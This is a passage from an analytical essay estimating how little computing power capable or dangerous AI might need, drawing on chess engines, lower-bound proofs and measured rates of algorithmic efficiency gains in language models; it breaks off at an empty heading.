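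But a programmer with so little computing power would filter only some of the pixels. Filtering one in 16 would cut the time to 0.07 seconds per image, or about 0.2 seconds for all three. Once the program has found the ball, it can search only the area around it in the next image. Cropping images this way let one engineer speed up a vision program from 8 frames a second on a fully loaded processor to 30 frames a second on 5 percent of it. Human eyes also see sharply in only a tiny part of their field of view. Vision would leave a 286 little time for thinking, but it doesn't rule the 286 out, and Yudkowsky had already allowed for clumsy movement.

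Memory is a more serious problem. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes, which would hold about 32 million parameters at 4 bits each, roughly a quarter as many as GPT-1 had in 2018. If an adult's knowledge takes up 10 gigabytes, as the one-card estimate originally assumed, that is about 600 times as much as the chip can address. A program can sometimes recompute results instead of storing them, but this takes extra operations, and the 286 has few to spare. A large disk could hold facts that the system rarely needs, as long as the system could find them.

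The 1995 home computer has the same problem, because it was much faster than a 286 but usually came with only 8 or 16 megabytes of memory. If Yudkowsky's guess is wrong, the reason is more likely to be too little memory than too little speed. But nobody has shown that human-level thought needs gigabytes, and a system that is dangerous in one field might need much less knowledge than an adult has.

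### What chess shows about science

Playing chess better than any person takes less than an insect's brain. A neural network can do it with fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has around a million neurons and a billion synapses. People once thought that playing chess well took most of a person's intelligence.

Comparing parameters with synapses understates how much computation the network does. It uses each parameter many times for every position and examines many positions before it moves, so it may well perform more operations than the bee's brain. Older kinds of chess program, which search through possible moves using rules that people wrote, are better evidence. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that the modern program Stockfish, running on a 486, a home-computer chip sold in 1994, would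 play as well as Deep Blue.

The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, reports that Stockfish 8 still reaches an Elo rating of about 3,000 on an ordinary 1997 processor, compared with 3,400 on modern hardware. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about three of every four points, and no human has reached 2,900. Better software therefore had the same effect as 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, or about ten years of progress in chips.

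The 486 performs at most 1e8 operations a second. A bee's brain performs between 1e8 and 1e9, if its synapses signal about as often as ours and each signal counts as one operation. Kasparov's brain, at Carlsmith's middle figure, performed 10 million times as many operations a second as the chip. Even if he used only 1 percent of his brain for chess, the program needed only 1/100,000 of the computing power he used. So for at least one task that people find very hard, the minimum computing power is far below the brain's.

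If science is like chess, a mind no more powerful than a crow's but designed for research might outdo human scientists. Ngo made the related point that evolution could have made people much better at science by giving them instincts for it, as it could have for soccer or music.

But programmers could write chess programs that need little computing power because they knew exactly what to compute. The rules fit on a page, a program can try out a move in a millionth of a second, and everyone agrees who has won. A scientist, however, often has to decide what question to ask, and testing an answer may take months in a laboratory.

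Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much science resembles games. Yudkowsky described research as some very shallow steps, many of medium depth and an occasional very deep one, and said it works only if all of them are in place. He thought that inventing a new field of engineering would take new concepts, though he couldn't rule out a scientist that had 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. Ngo predicted that mathematics would be like the board game Go, which AI had mastered without deep thought. AI systems have since proved major theorems, including one about the Fourier transform in 2026. This supports Ngo's prediction that AI could do mathematics, but the systems used large models, so it doesn't show that mathematics takes little computing power.

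Even if most of science is like chess, the total reduction in computation may be small. Suppose 90 percent of a scientist's thinking could be done with a ten-millionth of the computation, and the other 10 percent couldn't be reduced at all. The whole job would still need about a tenth of the original computation. Fitting it on a 1995 home computer would require large reductions in nearly every part of science, including the parts that nobody knows how to describe. Yudkowsky's two opinions are still consistent, because a deep thought might take few operations once somebody knows how to have it.

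### Seven possible gains over human learning

In Forethought's paper on a software intelligence explosion, Davidson and Houlden make the most detailed attempt to estimate how much better than human learning a training method could get. Their estimate is meant to show how far AI could improve through software alone after it takes over AI research. They list seven possible gains.

| Possible gain | Why human learning falls short | Factor |
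|---|---|---|
| More training for the brain's size | People die before their brains have seen enough data | 10 to 100,000 |
| More relevant data | Experts spend only a small part of their lives studying their field | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | Most teaching is far from ideal, and nobody can learn from superhuman examples | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical limits | Signals are slow, distant parts can't share what they learn, and each synapse adjusts using only nearby information | 3 to 100 |
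| The best of human variation | No one has all the genes that help thinking | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly, and a genome has room for only a short design | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination | People have to share ideas through language, while AIs could exchange their internal states | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000 and multiplying the high ones gives about 9e13, a range of roughly 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the top of the range to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some gains may overlap. That 10,000-fold cut is a judgment, and the figures for each gain also involve a lot of guesswork.

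The first gain accounts for 4 of the 10 orders of magnitude between the low and high totals. It comes from applying the Chinchilla rule for language models to the brain, which may not follow that rule. The other six gains multiply to about 700 at the low end and about 900 million at the high end.

Some of those six have clearer support. For example, the visual part of the brain has to learn to detect edges separately in a great many places, while an artificial network can learn one edge detector and use it across the whole image. But computer chips have limits too, especially in moving data, and evolution had the advantage of designing the brain's hardware and software together. The estimate for human variation rests on a rough calculation that doubling the computation in a person's learning would add about 30 IQ points, so 100 extra points would take about ten times as much computation.

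Subtracting these orders of magnitude from a human lifetime of learning, 1e24 FLOP, can give an implausibly low minimum. Subtracting four leaves 1e20 FLOP, or two weeks on an RTX 4090. Subtracting ten leaves 1e14 FLOP, which the card performs in just over a second and which could train a billion-parameter network on only about 17,000 tokens, far less than one book. Subtracting fourteen leaves 1e10 FLOP, about an eightieth of what Llama 3.1 405B uses to produce a single token.

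Forethought warns that its range describes how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute, not how much less compute could produce the same capability. The possible reduction in compute could be much smaller, because at some point there isn't enough left to learn anything general. For example, Forethought says nobody could train a general AI with only the computation GPT-4 uses for a single pass through its network.

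Several of the gains help more with one goal, either increasing ability or reducing the computing power needed. Superhuman examples can make a student better than any person, but they aren't needed to train a student of ordinary ability. Better coordination helps large teams and does little for a single small machine. Leaving out irrelevant study, however, could reduce the computing needed to train a competent specialist.

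### Why the two kinds of gain differ

Suppose each step up in capability takes 100 times more training compute with an old method but only about 3 times more with a new one. Suppose the new method also needs a lot of compute at the start, because a system trained with it has to learn some basics before it is useful.

| Capability | Old method (FLOP) | New method (FLOP) | Saving from the new method |
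|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1e22 | 3e22 | None; it costs 3 times more |
| Level 2 (human adult) | 1e24 | 1e23 | 10 times |
| Level 3 | 1e26 | 3e23 | About 300 times |
| Level 4 | 1e28 | 1e24 | 10,000 times |

Someone with 1e24 FLOP could reach level 2 with the old method or level 4 with the new one. Level 4 takes 1e28 FLOP with the old method, so the new method reduces the compute needed by 4 orders of magnitude. For a human-level system, the reduction is only 1 order of magnitude. On a graph of capability against compute, with compute in powers of ten, the lines for the two methods would cross below level 2 and spread apart above it. The new method would save the same factor at every level only if the lines were parallel.

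Chess programs seem to behave this way on very slow machines. In *The future of computer chess* (2025), a forum discussion, one hobbyist guesses that several modern techniques would add only about 100 rating points on an 8-bit home computer of the 1980s. The techniques rely on searching many moves ahead, and such a machine examines only 500 or 600 positions a second. *Measuring hardware overhang* also finds that chess programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than older ones do. Someone who tested the new techniques on a fast computer would overestimate how much they help on a slow one.

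A new method might help data centers much more than it helps a hobbyist with a gaming card. One that makes data centers a million times more productive might reduce the computing power needed for a merely dangerous system by a factor of ten. It could also reduce it by a factor of a million, and the data-center result alone wouldn't be enough to determine which.

### What a proven minimum would require

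These estimates all concern how low the compute requirement might go. A few mathematical results set actual lower limits for learning or computing, but none comes close to settling how little computing power dangerous general AI could need.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that powerful general predictors must be complex. His predictors read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For any predictor, you can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess, so the predictor gets every digit of that sequence wrong.

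For example, a predictor that always expects the last digit to repeat will fail forever on 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The program that defeats a predictor is only slightly longer than the predictor, since it consists of the predictor plus an instruction to flip each prediction. A predictor that can learn every sequence produced by programs of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long.

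Legg's theorem sets a minimum length for a general learner, not a minimum number of operations. It also covers sequences built to defeat the learner, which an AI may never meet, and people couldn't learn all of them either. The required length is also low in practice. If the brain's learning algorithm fits in 1e9 bits, as Forethought suggests, then about 125 megabytes is enough for a human-level learner before it has learned anything. A 286's memory holds 1.3e8 bits, and the theorem doesn't show that human-level learning needs more than that.

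Some precisely defined tasks have a known minimum number of operations. One is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. For a recording of n samples, the obvious method takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about n log n, and for six decades nobody found a method whose number of operations grew more slowly. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) that on November 24, 2026, OpenAI resolved the question for linear circuits, the standard model of computation for this task. It proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no linear circuit can do better, apart from a constant factor. The proof checker Lean has verified the result.

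For a million samples, the formulas give about 20 million operations for the 1965 method and 4.5 million for the new one, though they leave out constant factors that could change the comparison. So sixty years without an improvement didn't mean that the old method was the best possible. Finding the minimum number of operations took a proof, which put it only slightly lower than the old method's count.

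The proof was possible because the Fourier transform is an exact formula and the model allows only two kinds of step, adding numbers and multiplying them by fixed constants. Mathematicians can reason about every possible arrangement of those steps. General intelligence has no such formula, so a similar proof for it would first need an exact list of tasks and a passing score. It would then have to cover every program a computer could run.

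Any useful minimum number of operations would also need a stated limit on the machine's memory. With an impossibly large table of prepared answers, a machine could respond to any question by looking up the right entry, with hardly any computation. It would also need to be clear whether the minimum includes the work of filling that memory.

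## How fast the compute for a fixed capability has fallen

Developers keep matching earlier levels of ability with less compute, though nobody can prove how little general AI needs. To measure how fast the requirement is falling, researchers choose a capability, such as a score on a set of tests, and find the smallest training run that had reached it by each date. If one model reaches the score with 1e25 FLOP and another reaches it a year later with 1e24, the compute needed has fallen tenfold in a year. With more models, researchers plot training compute against release date, and the slope of the line gives the rate. The measured fall includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

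Some studies give a yearly factor and others a halving time. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln r.

Researchers have published estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 3, 10 or 60 each year. At those rates, the compute needed halves every 7.6, 3.6 or 2 months respectively. After three years, a capability that once took 1e26 FLOP would take about 4e24 at the slowest rate, 1e23 at the middle one and 5e20 at the fastest.

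### Catching up and moving ahead

The slope measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match something a model has already done. Frontier progress is a separate quantity, the improvement that better methods bring to the best models at a given amount of compute. Measuring it directly would require training an enormous model with methods from, for example, 2012, which nobody will pay for. Researchers instead train small models with old methods and extrapolate.

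The two rates can differ a lot. Unlike the leader, a developer who is catching up knows that the goal is reachable, can often read how the leader got there, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs.

Catch-up progress is the kind that bears on the minimum, because each model that matches an older one with less compute lowers the upper bound on what that capability needs. But catch-up starts only once some model has the capability, so we can't use its rate to predict when anyone will first build an AI as inventive as von Neumann, or how much compute that system will take.

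### From image classifiers to language models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early measurement by Hernandez and Brown, who rebuilt popular open-source models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the network that set the standard for image recognition in 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. That is 1.7-fold a year, or a halving every 15 months. A later statistical study of image recognition estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months.

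Ho and colleagues then made a similar estimate for language models. They gathered more than 400 models and had enough information to use 231 of them, released between 2012 and 2023. They measured capability by how well a model predicts the next token in standard collections of text, mainly Wikipedia articles.

They started from a known formula in which a model's prediction error shrinks as its parameters (N) and its training data (D) grow. They then assumed that each passing year has the same effect as multiplying N and D by constant factors, and fitted those factors to the 231 models. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two gains multiply, and the halving time for compute is

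T = 1 ÷ (1/T_N + 1/T_D),

where T_N and T_D are the halving times for the parameters and the data needed. If each halved every 16 months, compute would halve every 8.

The compute needed halved every 8.4 months by this estimate, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which people usually round to 3, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of roughly 2-fold to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study.

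The estimate is out of date because it stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, and covers only pretraining. Later stages of training can make a model far more useful without making it better at predicting Wikipedia. Byrnes also argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, citing experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, that the figure mostly reflects two one-time changes that help more as training runs grow.

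### Estimates from recent models

Tests of reasoning and coding are closer to the abilities that matter, but models outgrow each test within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through others that took both. The next step was to assume that

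capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Meta trained each of three families of Llama models with one recipe at several sizes, so differences within a family reveal k, which averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

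That answer depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. With the same rise in b, Llama 2's k of 0.20 would give a 4.4-fold yearly fall, and Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 would give a 12-fold fall. Ho and colleagues report a range of 1-fold (no fall) to 50-fold across the three families. They also left out models known to have learned from a stronger model. That makes sense for studying the frontier, but it may hide some of the progress in catching up. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

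Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. In two families of open models, 1 percent more training compute went with about 0.45 percent more time horizon. Progress in methods is whatever growth remains after subtracting the growth in compute:

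growth from methods = growth in time horizon ÷ 0.454 − growth in training compute,

with each growth rate in natural logarithms per year. For example, if time horizons double every seven months and training compute grows fourfold a year, the sum is 1.19 ÷ 0.454 − 1.39 = 1.23, a 3.4-fold yearly gain. The published estimate, from the actual data, is 3.5-fold, with a 95 percent interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

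Time horizons have grown faster since 2023, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a doubling time of 131 days for that period. If compute grows fivefold a year, the same formula then gives a yearly fall of about 14-fold in the compute needed for a fixed capability. This assumes that the exponent of 0.454 still holds for newer models. Whitfill and colleagues urge caution about that exponent because it comes only from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

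### The sixtyfold estimate and its critics

The highest well-known estimate is Aaron Scher's, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher took a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model.

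On the median line, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the lines Scher trusted more gives about 60-fold a year. Taking other evidence into account, Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

The individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and that spread alone is a reason for caution. But comparing two models from the same company also points to a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed for the same capability would fall about 40-fold in a year, although the newer model also reasoned at length before answering.

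Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe the developers of these two models used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The next company to reach the same score with ordinary methods would then seem to have made a great advance. Shah suggested giving one rate for catching up with wasteful models and another for catching up with efficient ones.

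Scher repeated the calculation without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the drop in the average was significant for removing two models.

The starting points are still unreliable. Most companies don't disclose their training compute, so many models are missing from the graph. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first to reach Grok 3's level, perhaps with less compute. GPT-4 is the starting point for the four lowest scores, though weaker models had probably reached some of them already. Both gaps make the lines too steep. Missing models can also hide progress at the later end of a line, and Shah expects that this usually matters more.

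Shah still thinks the true rate of catch-up is lower than the test scores suggest, but agrees that threefold is too low. Scher and Shah made similar forecasts for September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8e24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that the smallest training run to match it within a year would take 1.9e23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall, and Shah predicted 3e23, a 13-fold fall.

### Matching GPT-2 for $73

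The cost of matching GPT-2 is easier to follow, because the computer time at both ends is public. In 2019 OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2 on Google's TPU v3 hardware. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, works out the bill:

32 TPU v3 devices × 168 hours × $8 an hour ≈ $43,000.

In January 2026, Karpathy used a small program called nanochat to train a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on CORE, a combination of 22 benchmarks. The run took 3.04 hours on one server with eight H100 chips. At $24 an hour, it cost $73, about a 600th of the original cost of training GPT-2. Over seven years, the cost fell by an average of 2.5-fold a year.

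Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't reduce the compute needed. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold fall might divide:

| Source of the saving | Factor | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 6 | A dollar buys about 30 percent more FLOP each year |
| Learning algorithms | 5 | Better network designs and better rules for adjusting parameters |
| Optimization | 2.5 | Code that gets more useful work out of the same chips |
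| Data | 8 | Carefully selected educational pages instead of pages linked from Reddit |

The split is a guess. Byrnes chose factors that multiply to 600 and fit his view of the field, and he says he did not check them in detail.

Rental prices support the hardware figure. In 2019, a TPU v3 device with a peak speed of 420 trillion operations a second rented for $8 an hour. In 2026, an H100 with a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion rents for $3 an hour, which is roughly six times as much computing speed per dollar.

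The optimization figure is more doubtful. One critic listed training runs from 2019 to 2025 that reached 30 to 55 percent of their chips' peak speed, less than a twofold difference. GPT-2's run may have been less efficient than any of these, but nobody has shown that.

Later work on nanochat confirms that data matters. By early February 2026, the training time was down to 2.76 hours. In March, changing the dataset cut it to 2.02 hours, at a cost of about $48. This was a bigger improvement than any other recorded step since January.

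Only better algorithms and better data reduce the number of operations. Multiplying Byrnes's factors for those two gives a 40-fold fall in FLOP over seven years, which is much less than 600-fold. The fall per year is 1.7-fold, almost the same as the rate for AlexNet.

It is still enough to let a hobbyist train a model with GPT-2's abilities. Eight H100s are about as fast as 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards at 16-bit precision, so a single RTX 4090 could do the January run in about six days if the training fits in its memory.

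### Why the estimates disagree

Anson Ho, the first author of both Ho studies, describes the evidence as shoddy in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review for Epoch AI. One reason is that few models have both a known training compute and comparable test scores, and a line through two or three points can have almost any slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

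Errors in the data also tend to make the estimated fall too fast, because the smallest training run at each date is often one whose compute was underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis found a fall of about 200-fold a year because the database had wrong figures for a couple of models.

Another problem is that the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues treated all laboratories as having equally good methods at any one time. If one company reaches a score in January with 1e25 FLOP, and a company with better methods reaches it in July with 1e24, the compute needed appears to fall 100-fold a year even if neither company has improved. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could distort the results in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

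The benchmarks are another source of error, because developers can train for them. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on tests like the ones in the index, and sometimes on the questions themselves. A newer model can then match an older one's score while being less useful. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates only slightly, since some of what models learn from this training carries over to other tasks.

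The compute figures also usually cover only the model's own pretraining, so they leave out later training and any compute that went into a stronger model it learned from. A developer can also use less training compute by letting a smaller model reason for longer. The slope includes that reduction but not the extra compute needed to run the model.

Company insiders know more about their own training runs, but their figures are hard to interpret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year, up from 1.68-fold in a paper his team published in 2020. Byrnes finds this unbelievable, because fourfold a year for seven years would come to 16,000-fold. He suspects that companies count some gains twice. A company that buys more chips may lose efficiency in connecting them and later recover it. It may then credit the recovery to better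 methods, even though it has already counted that gain as part of having more chips. Others reply that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the past seven years.

Despite these problems, Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Unlike most of the earlier estimates, this counts all stages of training. The main argument for a fast rate is that quite different methods all give a severalfold fall each year. Ho also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same training compute and scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge. That comparison implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

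Ho raises a strong objection to the tenfold figure. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold gain each year would make its methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs don't look that different. Better data and changes that help most in large training runs could each explain much of the gap, but Ho isn't sure that they account for a gain that large.

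Tadepalli's estimate from October 2026 is much lower, at about 2.5-fold a year (range 1.5 to 7.5), but it doesn't contradict Ho's because it mainly concerns the compute needed to run a model. Its main source is the price of using open models that reach a fixed score on a science test, which fell 3.2-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025 after allowing for cheaper hardware. Tadepalli combined this with three older estimates based on training, one of which counts only gains that don't depend on scale and comes to 1.1-fold. The compute needed to run a model matters more to someone who hopes to run a dangerous one on a gaming card, and the evidence for a very fast fall is weaker for it than for training compute.

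| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Range | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 | not given | 15 |
| nanochat, using Byrnes's split | Matching GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | 1.7 | not given | 16 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5 | 2 to 37 | 6.6 |
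| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6 | 1 to 50 | 4.6 |
| Epoch AI review, 2026 | Judgment from all the evidence | 10 | 2 to 50 | 3.6 |
| MIRI, median line | Ten-benchmark index | 16 | 2 to 30,000 across lines | 3.0 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Ten-benchmark index | about 60 | as above | 2.0 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running compute | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 9.0 |

Barnett cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The slowest rates in the table come from matching one old model over seven years, and the fastest from drawing lines through models released within about two and a half years. Progress may really have sped up, since companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data and have far more researchers. But errors in the data also affect the slope more over short periods. For training models of the last few years, the best single figure seems to be about tenfold a year. It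 would be risky to assume that this rate holds for decades or applies to abilities the benchmarks don't test.

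## Whether efficiency gains run out

If the compute needed for a fixed capability kept falling tenfold a year, a system that takes 1e26 FLOP to train today would take 1e21 FLOP in five years, and one gaming card could do that in under five months. Current methods may waste nearly all the computation they use, in which case the requirement could keep falling for many orders of magnitude. Or researchers may find most of the savings within a few years of learning how to do something, after which the requirement barely falls. Yearly rates of improvement don't show which is true. Better evidence comes from experiments that test the components of modern methods separately, and from tasks where people have worked toward the same target for a long time.

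### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Before 2017, the standard language model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, looks back at the earlier words directly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small networks of both designs to find out which inventions from 2012 to 2023 had saved the most compute (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

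The researchers first swapped parts of a small Transformer one at a time: the activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input), the way the network marks each word's position, normalization (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network during training), and the schedule for how large those adjustments should be. Each change reduced the compute needed to reach the same prediction error by less than twofold. Together with the move from LSTMs to Transformers, the changes reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlap substantially, perhaps because several of them solve the same problem.

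Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. Some prediction error always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest shrinks as the training compute C grows:

LSTM: error = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: error = 86.2 × C^−0.093

The Transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as training compute grows. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^1.39, since the ratio of their scaling exponents is 0.093 ÷ 0.067 = 1.39. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, whose compute saving grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in C.

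They identified only one other change whose savings grow in this way. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a bigger network and more text, but it gave large models too little text. The Chinchilla rule corrected this in 2022. The correction makes almost no difference at around 1e20 FLOP, but it saves more and more compute as training runs get larger.

Extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, the savings since 2012 look like this:

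| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are ratios of logarithms because savings multiply (ln 352 ÷ ln 3,360 = 0.72). By this estimate, 2012 methods would have needed about 4e25 FLOP to match a 2023 run of 1.3e22 FLOP. For a run of 1e16 FLOP, the total saving was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain in chip performance over a decade if performance doubles every two years.

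For very small runs, a decade of research gained little. But capable models have come from large runs, and for those the upper bound on the minimum compute needed has dropped to a few thousandths or less of what it would be with the old design. One RTX 4090 running for a year performs 2.6e21 FLOP, which is much closer to the large runs than to the small ones. By the same extrapolation, a hobbyist training a model at that scale would need less than a thousandth of the compute that the old design would require.

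That saving came only once, however. Suppose a company switches to Transformers and then just trains bigger ones every year, without discovering anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its methods would seem to improve by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers. Researchers who fit one yearly rate to models of all sizes can mistake this for steady invention. Anyone who extends that rate into the future will then predict further falls in the computing power needed for a capability that has already had its one big saving.

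### How far to trust the small experiments

The largest LSTM run used about 1e17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the trend lines across five orders of magnitude. Ho, in the review for Epoch AI, calls this extrapolation heroic and points out that the amount of scale-dependence might itself depend on scale. The total saving is very sensitive to the slopes. With the error at 1e16 FLOP held at its measured value, the saving would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller, and about 36,000-fold if it were 25 percent larger. Better settings for LSTMs could also shrink the saving, since hardly anyone has looked for good ways to train large ones. The conclusion that scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain holds under all of these variations, but the 3,360-fold figure is little more than an order-of-magnitude guess.

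Other evidence suggests the dependence on scale is even stronger. Gundlach and colleagues count a fixed twofold saving for mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving grows with training compute. The saving is 7-fold at 1e22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 1e20 FLOP in the other.

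The study also has a selection effect, as Gundlach concedes in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. It covered improvements that had become historically important, and researchers mostly remember the ones that worked in ever larger models. Improvements that help only small training runs would have attracted less attention, though these are the ones that someone with a gaming graphics card needs.

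Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found some tricks of that sort. They estimate from published results that Transformers cut the computing needed for training 20- to 50-fold and mixtures of experts cut it 7- to 11-fold, mainly in large runs. Layer normalization and rotary position encoding, which marks each word's position, cut it about 1.7-fold each and should help at any size. Sanderson and colleagues then tested several changes on networks with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the table, a figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

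| Change | Saving at 50 million parameters | Saving at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus faster attention code | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares stored data within the network) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks back at only some earlier words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two changes hurt the smaller network and barely hurt the larger one, as one would expect of methods that need scale. But the improvements that should help equally at any size became much less effective when the network doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each run lasted only about a twelfth as long as full training would. Still, a 3.5-fold saving that shrinks as networks grow helps people with little compute, and it would mostly not show up in studies of frontier models.

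### Ceilings on each kind of gain

Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that most ways of making training more efficient have a limit. A program can't use more than 100 percent of a chip's speed, and a number can't take up less than one bit. Suppose a run uses 4-bit numbers and gets 40 percent of its chips' peak speed. Full use would make it 2.5 times faster. If halving the precision doubles the speed, one-bit numbers would make it another four times faster. Together, these changes would make the run at most ten times faster, and neither reduces the number of operations. Each new chip and each larger cluster creates new inefficiencies, so engineers can keep doing this work forever, but it doesn't produce endless exponential gains.

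Byrnes sets no hard limit on how much changes to the learning algorithm itself could reduce the computing power needed. He guesses that all such changes since the Transformer have probably reduced it less than tenfold in total, though he admits that he has never trained a language model. Eight years of slow progress is weak evidence of a ceiling, because eight years of work on LSTMs would have given no hint of the Transformer.

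Better data has recently cut the compute needed for training more than better algorithms have, at least in small runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 1e19 FLOP. Judged by scores on ten fairly easy tests, newer text cut the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, those reductions come to 44-fold, but going from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 cut compute about 15-fold, so here too the gains were smaller in combination.

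Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same web crawl, and selection from a fixed stock can't keep improving forever. Experts and AI models can write new text, but Patel and Han didn't test this. They suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with the good.

The main reply is that a ceiling applies to one way of doing a task, and efficiency gains start again when someone finds a new way. Gundlach and colleagues expect long periods of refinement separated by rare changes of design, and think future progress may depend on finding new designs. Byrnes also accepts this. He claims that people quickly get near the best efficiency a given approach allows, and he expects a different approach to replace language models.

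If so, the required compute falls in steps, and the history of language models contains only one large step, the Transformer. At the small scales where Gundlach and colleagues tested it directly, the Transformer reduced the compute required by a factor of somewhere between 8 and 29. It is therefore a poor precedent for a discovery that would make general AI possible on one gaming card, because such a discovery would have to save a great deal of compute in a run of modest size.

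### Contests with a fixed target

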